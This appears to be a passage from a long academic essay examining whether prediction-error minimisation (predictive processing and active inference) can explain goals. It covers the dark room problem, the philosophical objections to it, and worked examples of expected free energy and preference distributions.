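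Clark replies that natural selection would remove most of these robots, and Friston adds that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark then asks which of the many animals in a wood is the optimal one. Friston says that in principle one could rank them by the average surprise of their sensations. This is not a convincing measure of how well an animal is adapted. An earthworm may well have less varied sensations than a fox, but that would not make it better suited to the wood.

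Clark eventually accepts that the dark room does not attract creatures like us, and says that we still need to explain how we became such creatures. This defeats the crudest form of the objection. It also means that an animal leaves the room because of what it expects, and those expectations could be very inaccurate forecasts of what will happen to it there.

### Three worries under one name

In *The Problems with Prediction*, Andrew Sims (2017) separates three worries that the dark room raises. The first is whether the theory can specify which environment an organism should seek instead. The second is whether an organism that reduces surprise would ever explore, play or take more than it is used to. The third is whether the theory keeps any empirical content once its defenders have answered the first two.

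Most defenders appeal to the body to specify the environment. The brain also predicts internal signals, such as those for blood sugar and hydration, and expects them to stay in a healthy range. An animal in the dark room grows hungry and thirsty, and these feelings signal prediction error. Sims adds that mammalian eyes respond to changing light, so an animal might find the lack of change surprising in itself.

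The expectation of being fed must then persist even as the animal starves, and Sims asks where it could come from. Animals can learn some lasting expectations from the world, for example that two solid objects cannot occupy the same space. But such facts hold for every species, so expectations peculiar to one species must be innate. If the brain only represented these expectations as it does other things, prediction errors should revise them. Sims therefore considers whether the body keeps them fixed through processes such as metabolism.

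He uses cyanobacteria to illustrate how a body could hold a prior. These bacteria photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen at night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. Their internal clock works like a prior because it keeps a cycle of roughly 24 hours even without outside cues. If a bacterium photosynthesises when its clock is set to night, high levels of phosphate reset the clock, much as a prediction error would revise a prior. This shows that a prior can exist in chemistry, without a brain. However, an expectation of food helps an animal only if hunger cannot reset it, whereas the clock helps the bacterium because light can reset it.

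Sims takes his examples of the worry about exploration from Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. They asked in 2012 whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have dived back in, and whether someone who had always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be an improbable state for her. Sims answers that she also has a deeper prior about getting food and resources, which outweighs her expectation of staying poor. He adds that an agent unsure which state is best will try several, which would account for some exploration.

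The deeper prior correctly implies that she takes the ticket. But her own life provides little evidence for that prior, because she has rarely had enough. Sims himself accepts that the deeper such beliefs are, the more they look like states with high utility rather than high probability.

A defender could avoid these difficulties by accepting that some behaviour does not come from prediction. In model-free learning, an animal learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without a model of what causes the reward. An animal that had learned to seek food this way would leave the dark room. Sims doubts that many defenders will accept this, because it gives up the single mechanism that made the theory attractive. Clark and Pezzulo instead propose that a predictive model controls when the animal relies on model-free habits. Sims argues that reducing surprise then becomes the only motive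 again, so the original problem remains.

### Klein's objections and the exchange of 2020

In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein argued that predictive coding's solutions to the dark room problem are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain why choosing between actions could become intractable. An agent that represents value can compare possible outcomes by scoring them, but an agent with only predictions has to predict what it will do in each set of circumstances. For example, it must predict that it will drink when it is thirsty and near a stream, but run if there is also a wolf. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent give 1,024 combinations, whereas an agent that could score ten needs and dangers separately and add up the scores might need only ten numbers.

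Defenders can correctly reply that a hierarchical model does not have to list every combination, because it can build complex predictions from simpler ones. But some of those predictions will conflict, as when the agent predicts both that it will drink and that it will escape. The model must then use precision to rank them, where other theories use value.

Klein also discusses the claim by Hohwy and others that what we perceive is the brain's current best prediction. If this were literally true of the predictions that cause action, a thirsty man would reach for a glass because he hallucinated that he was already drinking. He would do better to perceive accurately both his thirst and his progress towards the glass.

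Klein also objects to Friston's comparison with natural selection. Klein denies that existing is the same as being well adapted, because evolution requires reproduction, and a change in the environment can make an animal sterile without killing it. Pacific salmon, for instance, swim upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards. This journey is hard to explain as a way of staying within the states in which a salmon can live.

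In 2020 Sun and Firestone revived the dark room problem in a short article. *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, describes how the article challenged the two usual answers. The first was that a dark room is surprising for a creature with bodily needs, but the worry was that this only redefines "surprising". The second was that leaving the room increases error now but reduces it in the long run. Sun and Firestone replied that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which do not seem to bring practical benefit even in the long run.

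Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answered that an animal optimistically predicts that it will be fed, and this prediction drives it out of the room. In a passage that Yon and colleagues quote, they say there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Seth and colleagues think this redefinition of desires as predictions has a principled basis, because the optimistic predictions have a definite role in causing action.

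Seth and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be curious to avoid surprise in the long run. Its actions change what it will sense later, so to keep its errors low over a long period, it should learn how the world responds to it. They express this through expected free energy, which rewards actions likely to bring new information.

Curiosity explains why an animal might leave a room when there is something to learn outside. But if the animal could stay in the room for life, it would make almost no prediction errors without learning anything about the outside. The long-run argument therefore works only if hunger will eventually drive the animal out, or if the animal values information for its own sake. Curiosity also does not explain why a starving animal looks for food first. Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, but they answer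 that the free energy principle is a framework for producing testable hypotheses that researchers have already used to make predictions about eye movements, among other things.

### Learning what is worth wanting

Klein returned to the subject in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). Philosophers call the belief-desire model of action Humean, after David Hume. Klein draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that any set of values can go with any set of beliefs. Two people may agree that a bottle contains whisky while only one of them wants it. That person may later stop wanting the whisky while still believing it is in the bottle.

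Junker and colleagues illustrate the resulting problem with an example about contaminated water. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts, "When I am thirsty, I drink water." This prediction has to resist revision, since otherwise she could remove the prediction error by concluding that she does not drink when thirsty. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she has to revise the prediction or she will poison herself. To explain both why she drinks and why she stops, the same prediction must both resist revision and allow it.

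An updating rule might allow revision only when she observes contamination, but it could not be ordinary Bayesian updating. Under Bayesian updating, a long period of thirst without water would also count as evidence against the prediction, so the longer she went without water, the less likely she would be to drink. She could build the exception into the prediction: "Unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water." But she would need further exceptions for poison, for water that belongs to someone else, for a medical test that requires fasting, and so on with no clear end. On Klein's view, a Humean agent has an easier time, because she keeps her beliefs about thirst and water and now prefers a bottle from a shop to the tap.

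Defenders can use the hierarchy to give a good answer to this particular case. The woman could keep the high-level prediction that she will be healthy and hydrated, and revise the lower-level prediction that she will drink from the tap. News of the contamination changes what she expects to happen if she drinks, which is an ordinary change of belief. Clark's view that desires are predictions over different timescales allows for this. If her model represents what water does to her body, it doesn't need the long list of exceptions.

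The answer works because only her means have changed, but people also change their ends. Someone who has loved sailing since childhood may gradually stop caring about it, although she sails as well as ever and knows just as much about boats. A prediction high in her hierarchy has then changed, and no gain in accuracy explains why. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that people can acquire goals from parents and peers, so they accept that such predictions can change during a lifetime. But if they change by a different rule from the one that fits predictions to evidence, the theory has in practice separated desires from beliefs.

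### One prediction for where the hand is and where it should be

A related objection applies even when an agent's goals do not change. Yon and colleagues point out that one state cannot both represent a hand as at rest and specify the goal of having it on a mug. Because precision is zero-sum, adjusting it only shifts the compromise between the two.

Suppose a hand is 40 centimetres from a mug. The brain predicts that the hand is at the mug, with a precision of 4, and the senses indicate its actual position, with a precision of 1. Weighting each position by its precision gives a combined estimate that the hand is 8 centimetres from the mug. This estimate is wrong about the hand's current position by 32 centimetres and would also leave the hand 8 centimetres short if used as the target of the movement. If the prediction's precision is 99, the estimate is 0.4 centimetres from the mug, which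 makes it a better target but a less accurate estimate of where the hand is. An agent that stored the current position and the target separately would know that the hand had not moved and had 40 centimetres to go.

Defenders can assign the two jobs to different predictions, as they do when they say that vision guides a reach while the brain discounts signals from the muscles. Yon and colleagues mention another possibility, deep temporal models, in which an agent has predictions about the state of the world and separate predictions about the actions it could take. They think accepting such models would mean that reducing error could only partly unify scientific explanation. The distinction is also useful for understanding addiction, since people with addictions may feel compelled to take a drug they expect to find unrewarding.

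### Whether action removes error or prevents it

Vance, in *Action Prevents Error*, asks what determines whether a prediction moves the body or is revised to fit the evidence. One suggestion is that the brain cannot revise certain predictions, such as those about blood sugar, so it can only act to fulfil them. Vance accepts that this works for systems that keep the body in a fixed range, and it offers an answer to the dark room problem. But most goals are much more flexible. Someone reaching for a cup has to keep correcting the movement, and may abandon it halfway if the cup turns out to be empty.

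Hohwy suggests that the predictions behind action concern what the agent would sense if it acted. Vance objects that such a conditional prediction produces no error to correct. "If I raised my arm, I would feel it rise" is already true while the arm hangs down. If it were false, the brain would have to change its model of the arm, and raising the arm would not make the conditional true. To cause movement, the brain would have to predict that the arm is up now.

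Switching precision back and forth during a movement is also difficult. In active inference, the same pathways carry the predictions that move the arm and the predictions that track it. To correct a reach, these pathways would have to alternate between the arm's desired position and its actual one. Vance doubts the brain could keep track of the desired path while using the same neurons to represent the arm's actual position.

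Vance's alternative combines predictive processing with optimal control. A separate controller sends a command to the muscles, and a copy of that command lets the brain predict how the movement will feel. If the arm moves as commanded, the sensations match the prediction and no large error occurs, whereas a large error would occur if the arm stayed still. On this account action prevents error, so the brain can track the arm's actual position throughout. Vance also thinks this account better explains why some patients who can no longer feel a limb's position at all can still move it accurately.

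Vance presents this as compatible with the claim that everything the mind does aims at minimising prediction error. But the error stays low whichever command the controller sends. If the controller commanded the arm to stay on the table, the brain would correctly predict that the arm would stay still. The choice between reaching and resting must therefore come from the controller, which in optimal control starts from a desired outcome. Vance's theory handles correction better than active inference does, but it places the goal in a part of the system whose function is not prediction.

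### Whether optimistic priors are desires under another name

Optimistic priors do get the animal out of the dark room. Junker and colleagues point out that the animal must expect both that its body will be in good condition and that the world can keep it so. In a barren winter landscape, it must go on expecting to find food. They cite Wiese, who says that this kind of adaptive action involves systematically misrepresenting the environment.

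A simulation that Friston and colleagues published in 2009 shows more clearly where the optimism comes from. As Junker and colleagues describe it, the researchers first showed the agent the correct sequence of actions without letting it intervene. Once the agent had learned to expect that sequence, they let it act, and it made its observations match what it had learned. The agent's predictions guided its actions, but the researchers had chosen which actions counted as correct.

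Junker and colleagues argue that a state has all the functions of a desire if it guides the choice of action, has a world-to-mind direction of fit, and changes independently of the agent's beliefs about its environment. An optimistic prior meets the first two conditions. But an agent whose optimistic priors can never change has fixed desires and cannot learn new values, as the example of the woman who stopped caring about sailing shows. If theorists give such priors an updating rule of their own, the priors also meet the third condition and are desires in the full sense.

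The theory still offers a real simplification by expressing beliefs and desires in the same mathematical form, as probabilities, but states that share this form can play different roles. Junker and colleagues note that "belief" in the Bayesian sense means only a probability distribution, which does not settle whether the agent should change the distribution or the world when the two disagree.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019) studied the problem with a simulated agent in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. They take the more radical view that the paradox comes mainly from the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. If an animal's model exists to guide action, it can be wrong in ways that help the animal. This may well be the best way to solve the dark room problem for active inference, but it does not support the view that accuracy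 produces agency.

### Whether any behaviour could count against the theory

No one can observe an optimistic prior directly, so theorists often have to infer it from behaviour. If a woman rides a rollercoaster while her brother stays on the ground, they can say that she expected excitement and he expected calm. If he had ridden and she had stayed on the ground, they could have swapped the priors, so this kind of explanation fits whatever happens.

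Belief-desire psychology has the same weakness, since we can also see the woman on the ride and then credit her with a desire for excitement. But a Humean does not claim to derive her desires from how well she predicts. The sufficiency claim needs some such derivation, and a prior that we infer from her taking the ride cannot explain why she took it.

Friston calls the circularity in his principle deliberate and compares it with natural selection, in which fit organisms are the ones that survive. Klein replies, in a passage Sims quotes, that tautologies do not explain why things happen, whereas good explanations give a causal story. Sims thinks the comparison helps Friston, because natural selection also looks true by definition but is still an empirical theory about a causal process. But a biologist can measure finches' beaks before a drought and predict which birds will survive. To use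 priors the same way, researchers would have to identify them before seeing the behaviour the priors are meant to explain.

In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) criticise predictive processing itself rather than the free energy principle. They say a theory can fail because it has counterexamples, or because it allows models of things that cannot happen. Defenders can usually handle a counterexample by adding to the theory. A theory that allows everything has a more serious problem, because it carries no information about the world.

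Miłkowski and Litwin give the example of the female cricket, which probably does not need a generative model to walk towards the male's song. On the usual account, signals about the sound travel up through her nervous system, and other signals travel down and adjust its sensitivity. A defender of predictive processing could remove this apparent counterexample by relabelling the upward signals as prediction errors and the downward ones as predictions. They conclude that predictive processing is at present a universal modelling tool with no limit on its adjustable parts, though they accept that researchers can test individual models built with it.

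This is close to how Seth and colleagues defend the free energy principle. They say its value lies in the hypotheses it generates. A framework can be useful without being testable itself. But if it can describe any behaviour, its ability to describe goal-directed behaviour does not show that prediction is enough to produce goals.

The theory is easiest to test where researchers have independent evidence of the prior. During a fever, for example, the brain regulates body temperature around a higher target than usual. A doctor who knows that an infection has just raised this target can predict that a patient at 38 °C will shiver, although a healthy person at that temperature would sweat. It is much less clear what a researcher could measure in advance to identify the prior that leads someone to attend a poetry reading.

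## Formal models: where the goals enter in expected free energy

An agent's goals are easier to identify in the newer models of active inference than in those that rely on optimistic priors. In 2015 Friston and his colleagues introduced agents that compare policies before acting. The modeller must specify such an agent's preferred outcomes separately from its beliefs about the world, and can therefore hold its predictions fixed, change its preferences, and calculate how its behaviour changes.

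### The A, B and C matrices

At each time step in these models, the world is in one of several hidden states, the agent receives an observation, and it chooses an action. The observation depends only on the current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state, and matrix B holds the probability of each change of state under each action. Together they are the agent's beliefs about how its world works. C is a probability distribution over observations that represents the agent's preferred outcomes.

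Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, built an agent of this kind for a simulated frozen lake, a grid of nine squares. One of two squares holds a Frisbee and the other has a hole, but the agent doesn't know at the start which is which. Its A matrix links each square to what the agent observes there, including a positive score at the Frisbee and a negative score at the hole. Its B matrix specifies how moves change the agent's position, for example that a step to the right from square 4 leads to square 5. The positive score is attractive only because of C, where Sajid and colleagues gave it a value of 4 and the negative score a value of −4 on a logarithmic scale. Without C, "positive" is only a label for one of the observations. The difference of 8 makes the positive score e^8, or about 3,000, times as probable as the negative score in the agent's preferences.

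The agent minimises variational free energy, using A and B to work out where it probably is and to forecast where each policy would take it. C enters when the agent chooses between policies by minimising expected free energy. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes these as two separate minimisations, one for perception and one for action. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) similarly describes an active inference agent as consisting of a prediction model and a preference model.

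### How an agent scores a policy

In the form that Sajid and colleagues give, the expected free energy of a policy is

G(policy) = KL[Q(o|policy) || C(o)] + expected ambiguity

Q(o|policy) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the policy. The first term, which many papers call risk, measures how far this forecast is from the preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is the expected entropy of observations given states, so it is high for a policy that leads into fog or other conditions where the signals are unreliable. A lower G makes a policy more likely:

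P(policy) = e^(−G(policy)/β) / Σ e^(−G/β)

The sum runs over all the policies the agent is considering. This rule is a softmax of −G, with a temperature β that sets how strongly the agent favours the better policies.

Suppose an agent stands between two doors. Policy L takes it through the left door, which leads to a red room with probability 0.9 and a blue room with probability 0.1. Policy R takes it through the right door, where the probabilities are the other way round. Both rooms are well lit, so once the agent is inside, the colour always shows which room it is in. The ambiguity is therefore zero, even though the agent cannot be sure beforehand which room it will reach. If C gives red 0.8 and blue 0.2, the scores are

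G(L) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04

G(R) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.15

At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses L with a probability of about 0.75. Two other agents have the same A and B but a different C:

| Preferred outcomes in C | G(L) | G(R) | Probability of choosing L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0.8, blue 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Red 0.2, blue 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
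| Red 0.5, blue 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

All three agents make the same forecasts about the doors, so no test of those forecasts could distinguish them. Yet one usually goes left, one usually goes right, and one has no preference. The first two would differ slightly more if each door always led to its usual room and the agents knew this, with the first choosing L with probability 0.80 and the second with probability 0.20. The temperature affects only how consistently an agent chooses the door it prefers. At a temperature of 0.25, the first agent chooses L with probability 0.99, while the third stays at 0.5.

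If a third door always led to the red room, its G would be ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, so the first agent would rate it worse than the left door, which sometimes leads to blue. Sajid and colleagues explain that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas an active inference agent aims for outcomes in the same proportions as in C. A modeller who wants an agent that always seeks red can put nearly all the probability in C on red.

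### An agent with no preferences

The third agent has no preference between red and blue, but its G still differs between some policies. If a further door led to the red and blue rooms equally often, it would have a G of 0, and the agent would favour it over the left and right doors, which have a G of 0.37. With an even C, G is lowest for policies whose observations reveal most about the hidden state. Here the agent would learn from the colour which room it was in, when it had thought both equally likely. A lamp that flickered at random between red and blue would be just as hard to predict but would reveal nothing about the hidden state, and its ambiguity would raise G to 0.69.

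An agent without preferences is therefore curious. Seth and colleagues relied on this part of expected free energy when they argued that a predictive agent would leave the dark room. Sajid and colleagues tested what curiosity achieves on its own by removing all preferences from the frozen-lake agent and leaving the rest of its model unchanged. Reaching the Frisbee earned 100 points. When the Frisbee stayed in one place, the agent with preferences averaged 99.9 points and the agent without them averaged 50.0. For the agent without preferences, falling into the hole was as good as finding the Frisbee, because either event revealed the locations of both the hole and the Frisbee.

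Sajid and colleagues add that in a lake that never changes, this agent will eventually have almost nothing left to learn, and its behaviour will lose its purpose. It will then be close to the fair test of the sufficiency claim, which is a system that predicts well, can act, and pursues nothing. A defender can object that nine squares are soon explored, and that a large, changing world might keep such an agent exploring indefinitely. Even then, it would walk into holes whenever they were informative.

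Other runs show how much the details of C matter. Sajid and colleagues made one agent dislike holes but left it indifferent to the Frisbee. It knew that the hole was on one of two squares, so it avoided both until its 15 moves ran out, and it scored zero. An agent that liked the Frisbee and was indifferent to holes averaged 99.5.

### Whether C is a desire

Junker and colleagues argue that C meets all their conditions for a desire, including independence from the agent's beliefs about its environment. They imagine an agent that prefers red and explores a world in which everything turns out to be blue. It records this in A and comes to predict blue everywhere without error, but C does not change, so it still prefers red. With the numbers from the two doors, every policy in the blue world has a G of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, so the agent has no reason to favour any of them. If someone then opened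 a door to a room that was certainly red, that policy would have a G of 0.22, and the agent would choose it over a single blue alternative with probability 0.8.

The separation also helps explain ordinary conflicts of motive. Someone on a diet may know that she would enjoy a slice of cake and still not eat it. In the older theory, which relies on optimistic priors, she has to stubbornly predict that she will not eat the cake. Junker and colleagues explain that in the newer theory she can correctly expect the cake to satisfy one of her preferences and still choose another policy, because she gives more precision to her diet.

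This separation leads to the dilemma Junker and colleagues see between keeping a single kind of mental state and explaining all of agency. If the theory adopts C, it can explain planning and conflicts of motive, but it then contains desires as well as beliefs. If it rejects C and keeps only optimistic priors, it has one kind of state but struggles to explain how values change, which is Klein's problem, and how agents choose between equally good options.

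The frozen lake results support the first half of this argument. When Sajid and colleagues wrote a conventional reward function into C, their agent behaved almost exactly like one that used Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which the designer specifies rewards explicitly. With a reward for the Frisbee and a penalty for the hole, the two agents averaged 99.5 and 99.8 points. C can evidently serve as a reward, and modellers often use it that way. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes a common method of setting C so that the agent most prefers the observations the designer has chosen as rewards. Yet according to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), researchers have largely overlooked how to specify C.

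Parr, Pezzulo and Friston take the opposite view in their 2022 book. In a passage that Junker and colleagues quote, they treat an agent's preference for a course of action as a belief about what it will do and encounter. They concede that this looks strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning, and write that it "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) makes the same claim more technically, describing preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning.

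One could defend this reading by treating C as the agent's belief about itself. The first agent in the example would then believe that it sees red 80% of the time. This belief is roughly right, because the agent chooses L with probability 0.75 and so sees red on about 70% of its trips. The second agent expects red 20% of the time and sees it about 30% of the time, and the third expects it 50% of the time and sees it exactly that often.

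All three beliefs are roughly true, however, because each agent acts on its own belief. If the first agent adopted the second agent's C, it would soon see mostly blue, and its new belief would be no less accurate than the old one. Accuracy therefore does not favour red over blue. If accuracy favours any of the agents, it favours the one with no preferences, because that agent's forecast of itself is perfect. Parr and his colleagues can call C a belief, but accurate prediction cannot explain why an agent has one such belief rather than another.

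The free energy principle does not settle the matter either. Friston has sometimes concluded from it that goals and rewards do not really exist, but Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle. On the first reading, every system that keeps its organisation must contain a mechanism for minimising free energy. If that mechanism excludes desires, C cannot be such a system. On the second, the principle implies only that an observer can describe any such system as if it minimised free energy, so the mechanism inside could include desires. Junker and colleagues also report that Smith and colleagues (2022), who work within the theory, identify terms in expected free energy that function as desires.

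### Learning what to prefer

C would be less of a problem for the sufficiency claim if an agent could learn it from experience, as it learns A and B. Sajid and colleagues tried this on the frozen lake. Their agent keeps a tally for each outcome, starting at 1, and adds to it each time it observes that outcome. The proportions of the tallies then determine C. If we ignore the safe squares the agent crosses on the way, then after ten falls into the hole the tallies would be 11 for the hole and 1 for the Frisbee. The probabilities in C would be 0.92 for the hole and 0.08 for the Frisbee, so the agent would head for the hole.

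In one set of runs, the agent came across the hole first, fell in again and again, and came to prefer it. In other runs it kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When Sajid and colleagues let the agent learn about the lake and its own preferences together, it explored at first, because it could learn something from each new square, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

Sajid and colleagues accept that these preferences can conflict with the reward in the environment. In their view, an active inference agent still succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and persists over time, and an agent that always hides in holes meets both conditions. However, the simulated agent persists only because the program puts it back at the start after each fall. A skater who learned to prefer holes in the ice would not survive long enough to develop a consistent way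 of behaving.

Junker and colleagues object that frequency is the wrong basis for a preference. In their example, an agent stays in an Italian village with one restaurant and orders at random from a menu it cannot read. By chance it eats spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. Because it prefers what it has eaten most often, it begins to order spaghetti, which strengthens the preference, and it ends up eating spaghetti for life. A person might tire of spaghetti, or might know after one mouthful of another dish that she never wanted that dish again. People also don't need repeated experience of pain to dislike it.

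They also argue that if C and the beliefs in A and B are learned from the same evidence by the same rule, they should converge, so that the agent comes to like whatever it expects. This is right about the outcomes the agent usually gets, since the tally cannot give it a preference for something it has never had. But in the runs on the lake, C does not simply copy the rest of the model. An agent could have a complete and correct map of the lake and prefer either the hole or the Frisbee, depending on which it met first.

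The two-door example is just as sensitive to early luck. Suppose C follows the agent's experience and the temperature is 0.25. An agent that starts with a preference for red of 0.51 will on average drift towards 0.90, because it sees more red than it expected and raises its preference each time. One that starts at 0.49 will on average drift towards 0.10. The agents live in the same building and learn by the same rule, and both end up with an accurate view of what they usually see. Prediction can therefore strengthen a slight preference, but here both that initial preference and the learning rule come from elsewhere. The rule can also be separated from the rest of the theory. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) describes Pepper, a mechanism for learning preferences, and notes that it could easily be added to other reinforcement-learning agents.

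### Where expected free energy comes from

Curiosity is the one motive in these models that does not come from C. If it followed from minimising free energy, a system that only reduced its prediction errors would at least seek knowledge. Many papers suggest that curiosity does follow. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), for example, defines the expected free energy of a policy as the variational free energy the agent expects to incur by following it. The usual argument, a *reductio ad absurdum*, is that an agent that must minimise free energy cannot consistently expect to choose policies that raise it, so it must expect to choose policies that will keep it low.

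Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, deny that the two quantities are related in this way. Variational free energy uses the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after it has made an observation. To extend it into the future, one would naturally take the beliefs the agent would have after each possible observation and average over those observations. Millidge and colleagues call the result the free energy of the future. Expected free energy uses the agent's beliefs before the observation instead. This one substitution changes the result by the information gain, which is the amount the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs:

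expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

An agent that minimises expected free energy seeks information, while one that minimises the free energy of the future avoids it. This is because the complexity term of variational free energy penalises beliefs for moving away from the prior. Applied to the future, this penalty discourages an agent from learning anything that would change its beliefs.

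The difference can reverse a choice. The first agent in the two-door example has a G of 0.04 for the left door and 0.22 for the door that always leads to red (the red door), so it favours the left door. Seeing the colour behind the left door would bring an information gain of 0.33, while the red door would bring none. The free energy of the future is therefore 0.36 for the left door and still 0.22 for the red door, so the agent now favours the red door, even though its beliefs and preferences are the same. With an even C, the free energy of the future would be the same for every policy in the example, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

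Millidge and colleagues note that their conclusions concern models with discrete time steps and might differ in continuous time. For discrete-time models, the consequence for the free energy principle is serious. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) points out that unless expected free energy can be shown to be the expectation of variational free energy, no one can claim that an agent minimising the first also minimises the second.

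Sajid and colleagues concede that the *reductio* does not determine how to construct expected free energy, and that theorists usually choose the standard form because it produces both exploration and the pursuit of preferred outcomes. In a footnote on Millidge and colleagues, they add that the alternatives may be plausible in theory but lose features of observed behaviour they want to capture. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, since animals are curious and a model of their behaviour should reproduce that. But it means that theorists included curiosity because they had observed it, rather than deriving it from prediction.

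The footnote concerns a third quantity, the free energy of the expected future, which Millidge and colleagues propose. It measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires, and equals G without the ambiguity term. Sajid and colleagues say it produces agents that do not seek information, whereas Millidge and colleagues say it keeps the information-seeking part of expected free energy. In the two-door example, each claim is partly right. An agent with an even C would still favour varied outcomes, but it would rate the flickering lamp as highly as the door that led to either room, even though it would learn something only from the door.

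The literature also contains several formulas for expected free energy, which are not always equivalent. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) looks for a single definition from which all of them follow. One definition has a known justification, but only two of the formulas follow from it. Another yields them all, but no one has yet justified it, and it restricts what an agent can prefer, because preferences over observations have to be compatible with the likelihood matrix A. If every lamp in an agent's model flickers to blue at least a tenth of the time, for instance, the agent could not prefer to see only red. This would limit an agent's preferences to what it believes possible, but would not determine which of the possible outcomes it prefers.

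More recent work tries to rebuild the link with variational free energy. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) presented the main result as the "Expected Free Energy Theorem", and the 2026 version by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries adds tests in three simulated environments. The method multiplies an ordinary generative model of the future by a preference prior, which has the same role as C but covers hidden states rather than observations, and by three "epistemic priors". The first favours plans that could lead to many different states, the second favours states that produce clear observations, and the third favours observations that would teach the agent about the parameters of its model. The variational free energy that the agent minimises for this enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of its plans, plus a complexity term and a constant.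 The most probable plans are then those with the lowest sum of G, complexity and a penalty for low prior probability.

This is a real achievement, because perception and planning now minimise the same kind of quantity. But it does not refute Millidge and colleagues, who showed that curiosity does not follow from minimising free energy under an ordinary model of the future. Nuijten and colleagues get curiosity by adding priors that favour informative plans. These priors are unusual, since each depends on the agent's current beliefs instead of being fixed in advance. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which extends the method to learning, describes the strategy as "we keep the objective and change the model".

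The objective also needs some adjustment. Many methods of planning as inference assume the agent has already achieved its goal and infer which actions probably led there. Nuijten and colleagues describe a known fault in this approach, called optimistic inference. Someone who assumed she had crossed a frozen lake safely would conclude that the ice had held, whichever route she took, and might then choose a route over thin ice. An earlier proposal they discuss corrects this with an extra entropy term, on the grounds that an agent cannot control chance events in its environment. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* likewise adds a correction for policies in which each action depends on the current state. Without it, variational free energy would reward the agent for leaving its next action random.

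The simplest of the three environments is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm it is. According to Nuijten and colleagues, the epistemic priors are necessary and sufficient for the kind of information-gathering that makes an agent visit the cue. These priors do not determine where the agent goes after reading the cue. If the preference prior favoured the empty arm, the same agent could use the cue to avoid the reward.

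## Theory: whether accurate beliefs make goals consistent and plans stable

An agent that already has goals may still pursue them inconsistently. Suppose a forecaster whose probabilities are all correct prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to an orange, and an orange to an apple. She owns an apple, and a trader offers her swaps at £1 each. She pays to exchange the apple for an orange, the orange for a pear, and the pear for an apple. After three trades she has an apple again and £3 less.

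She made no factual mistake. She knew what each swap would cost and could have predicted the final outcome beforehand. Better forecasts would not help her, because the fault is in her preferences.

Planning ahead can reduce the loss. Suppose she knows that the trader will make exactly three offers and will leave if she refuses one. If she held the pear, she would buy the apple, so accepting the second offer would leave her with an apple. She prefers the orange, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and loses only £1. If the trader planned only two offers, buying the orange would lead her to buy the pear. She prefers her apple to the pear, so she would refuse the first offer. Accurate prediction saves her £2 in both cases. But she now buys the orange if the number of offers is odd and keeps the apple if it is even, although that number has nothing to do with the fruit.

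### Why preferred outcomes cannot form a circle

An active inference agent with a single distribution C over these three fruits could not have the forecaster's preferences. If C gives the apple a probability of 0.5, the pear 0.3 and the orange 0.2, their logarithms are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. To reproduce her preferences, the apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the orange's, and the orange's higher than the apple's, which is impossible. *pymdp* (2022) describes a software library for building such agents. The library calculates how well a policy serves the agent's goals by multiplying the expected probability of each observation by the logarithm of its probability under C and adding up the results, so each outcome and each policy has one number.

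Gershman points out that this assumes an outcome's utility equals the logarithm of its prior probability. Free energy theorists usually stipulate that it does, and he notes that this kind of planning is then Bayesian decision theory in a different notation. A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if they are consistent, so the stipulation already assumes consistency.

The formalism therefore assumes a consistent ranking at any moment and does not derive it from accuracy. An agent with the same C and completely false beliefs would rank the fruits just as consistently. It might look for apples in the wrong cupboard every time, but no trader could exploit its preferences by leading it through a cycle of trades.

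*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) derives a preference distribution for an agent that maximises utility but can process only a limited amount of information while deliberating. If the agent can observe the state of the world directly, it behaves exactly like an active inference agent. If it cannot, the two may differ. Under the paper's assumptions, their preference distributions match only if utility is linear or active inference allows each agent to have its own utility function. The paper finds the second option hard to reconcile with the physicalist philosophy behind active inference. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that the utility approach requires a utility function, while active inference requires a distribution of how often the agent would like each outcome to occur, so the modeller has to supply the ranking of outcomes in both.

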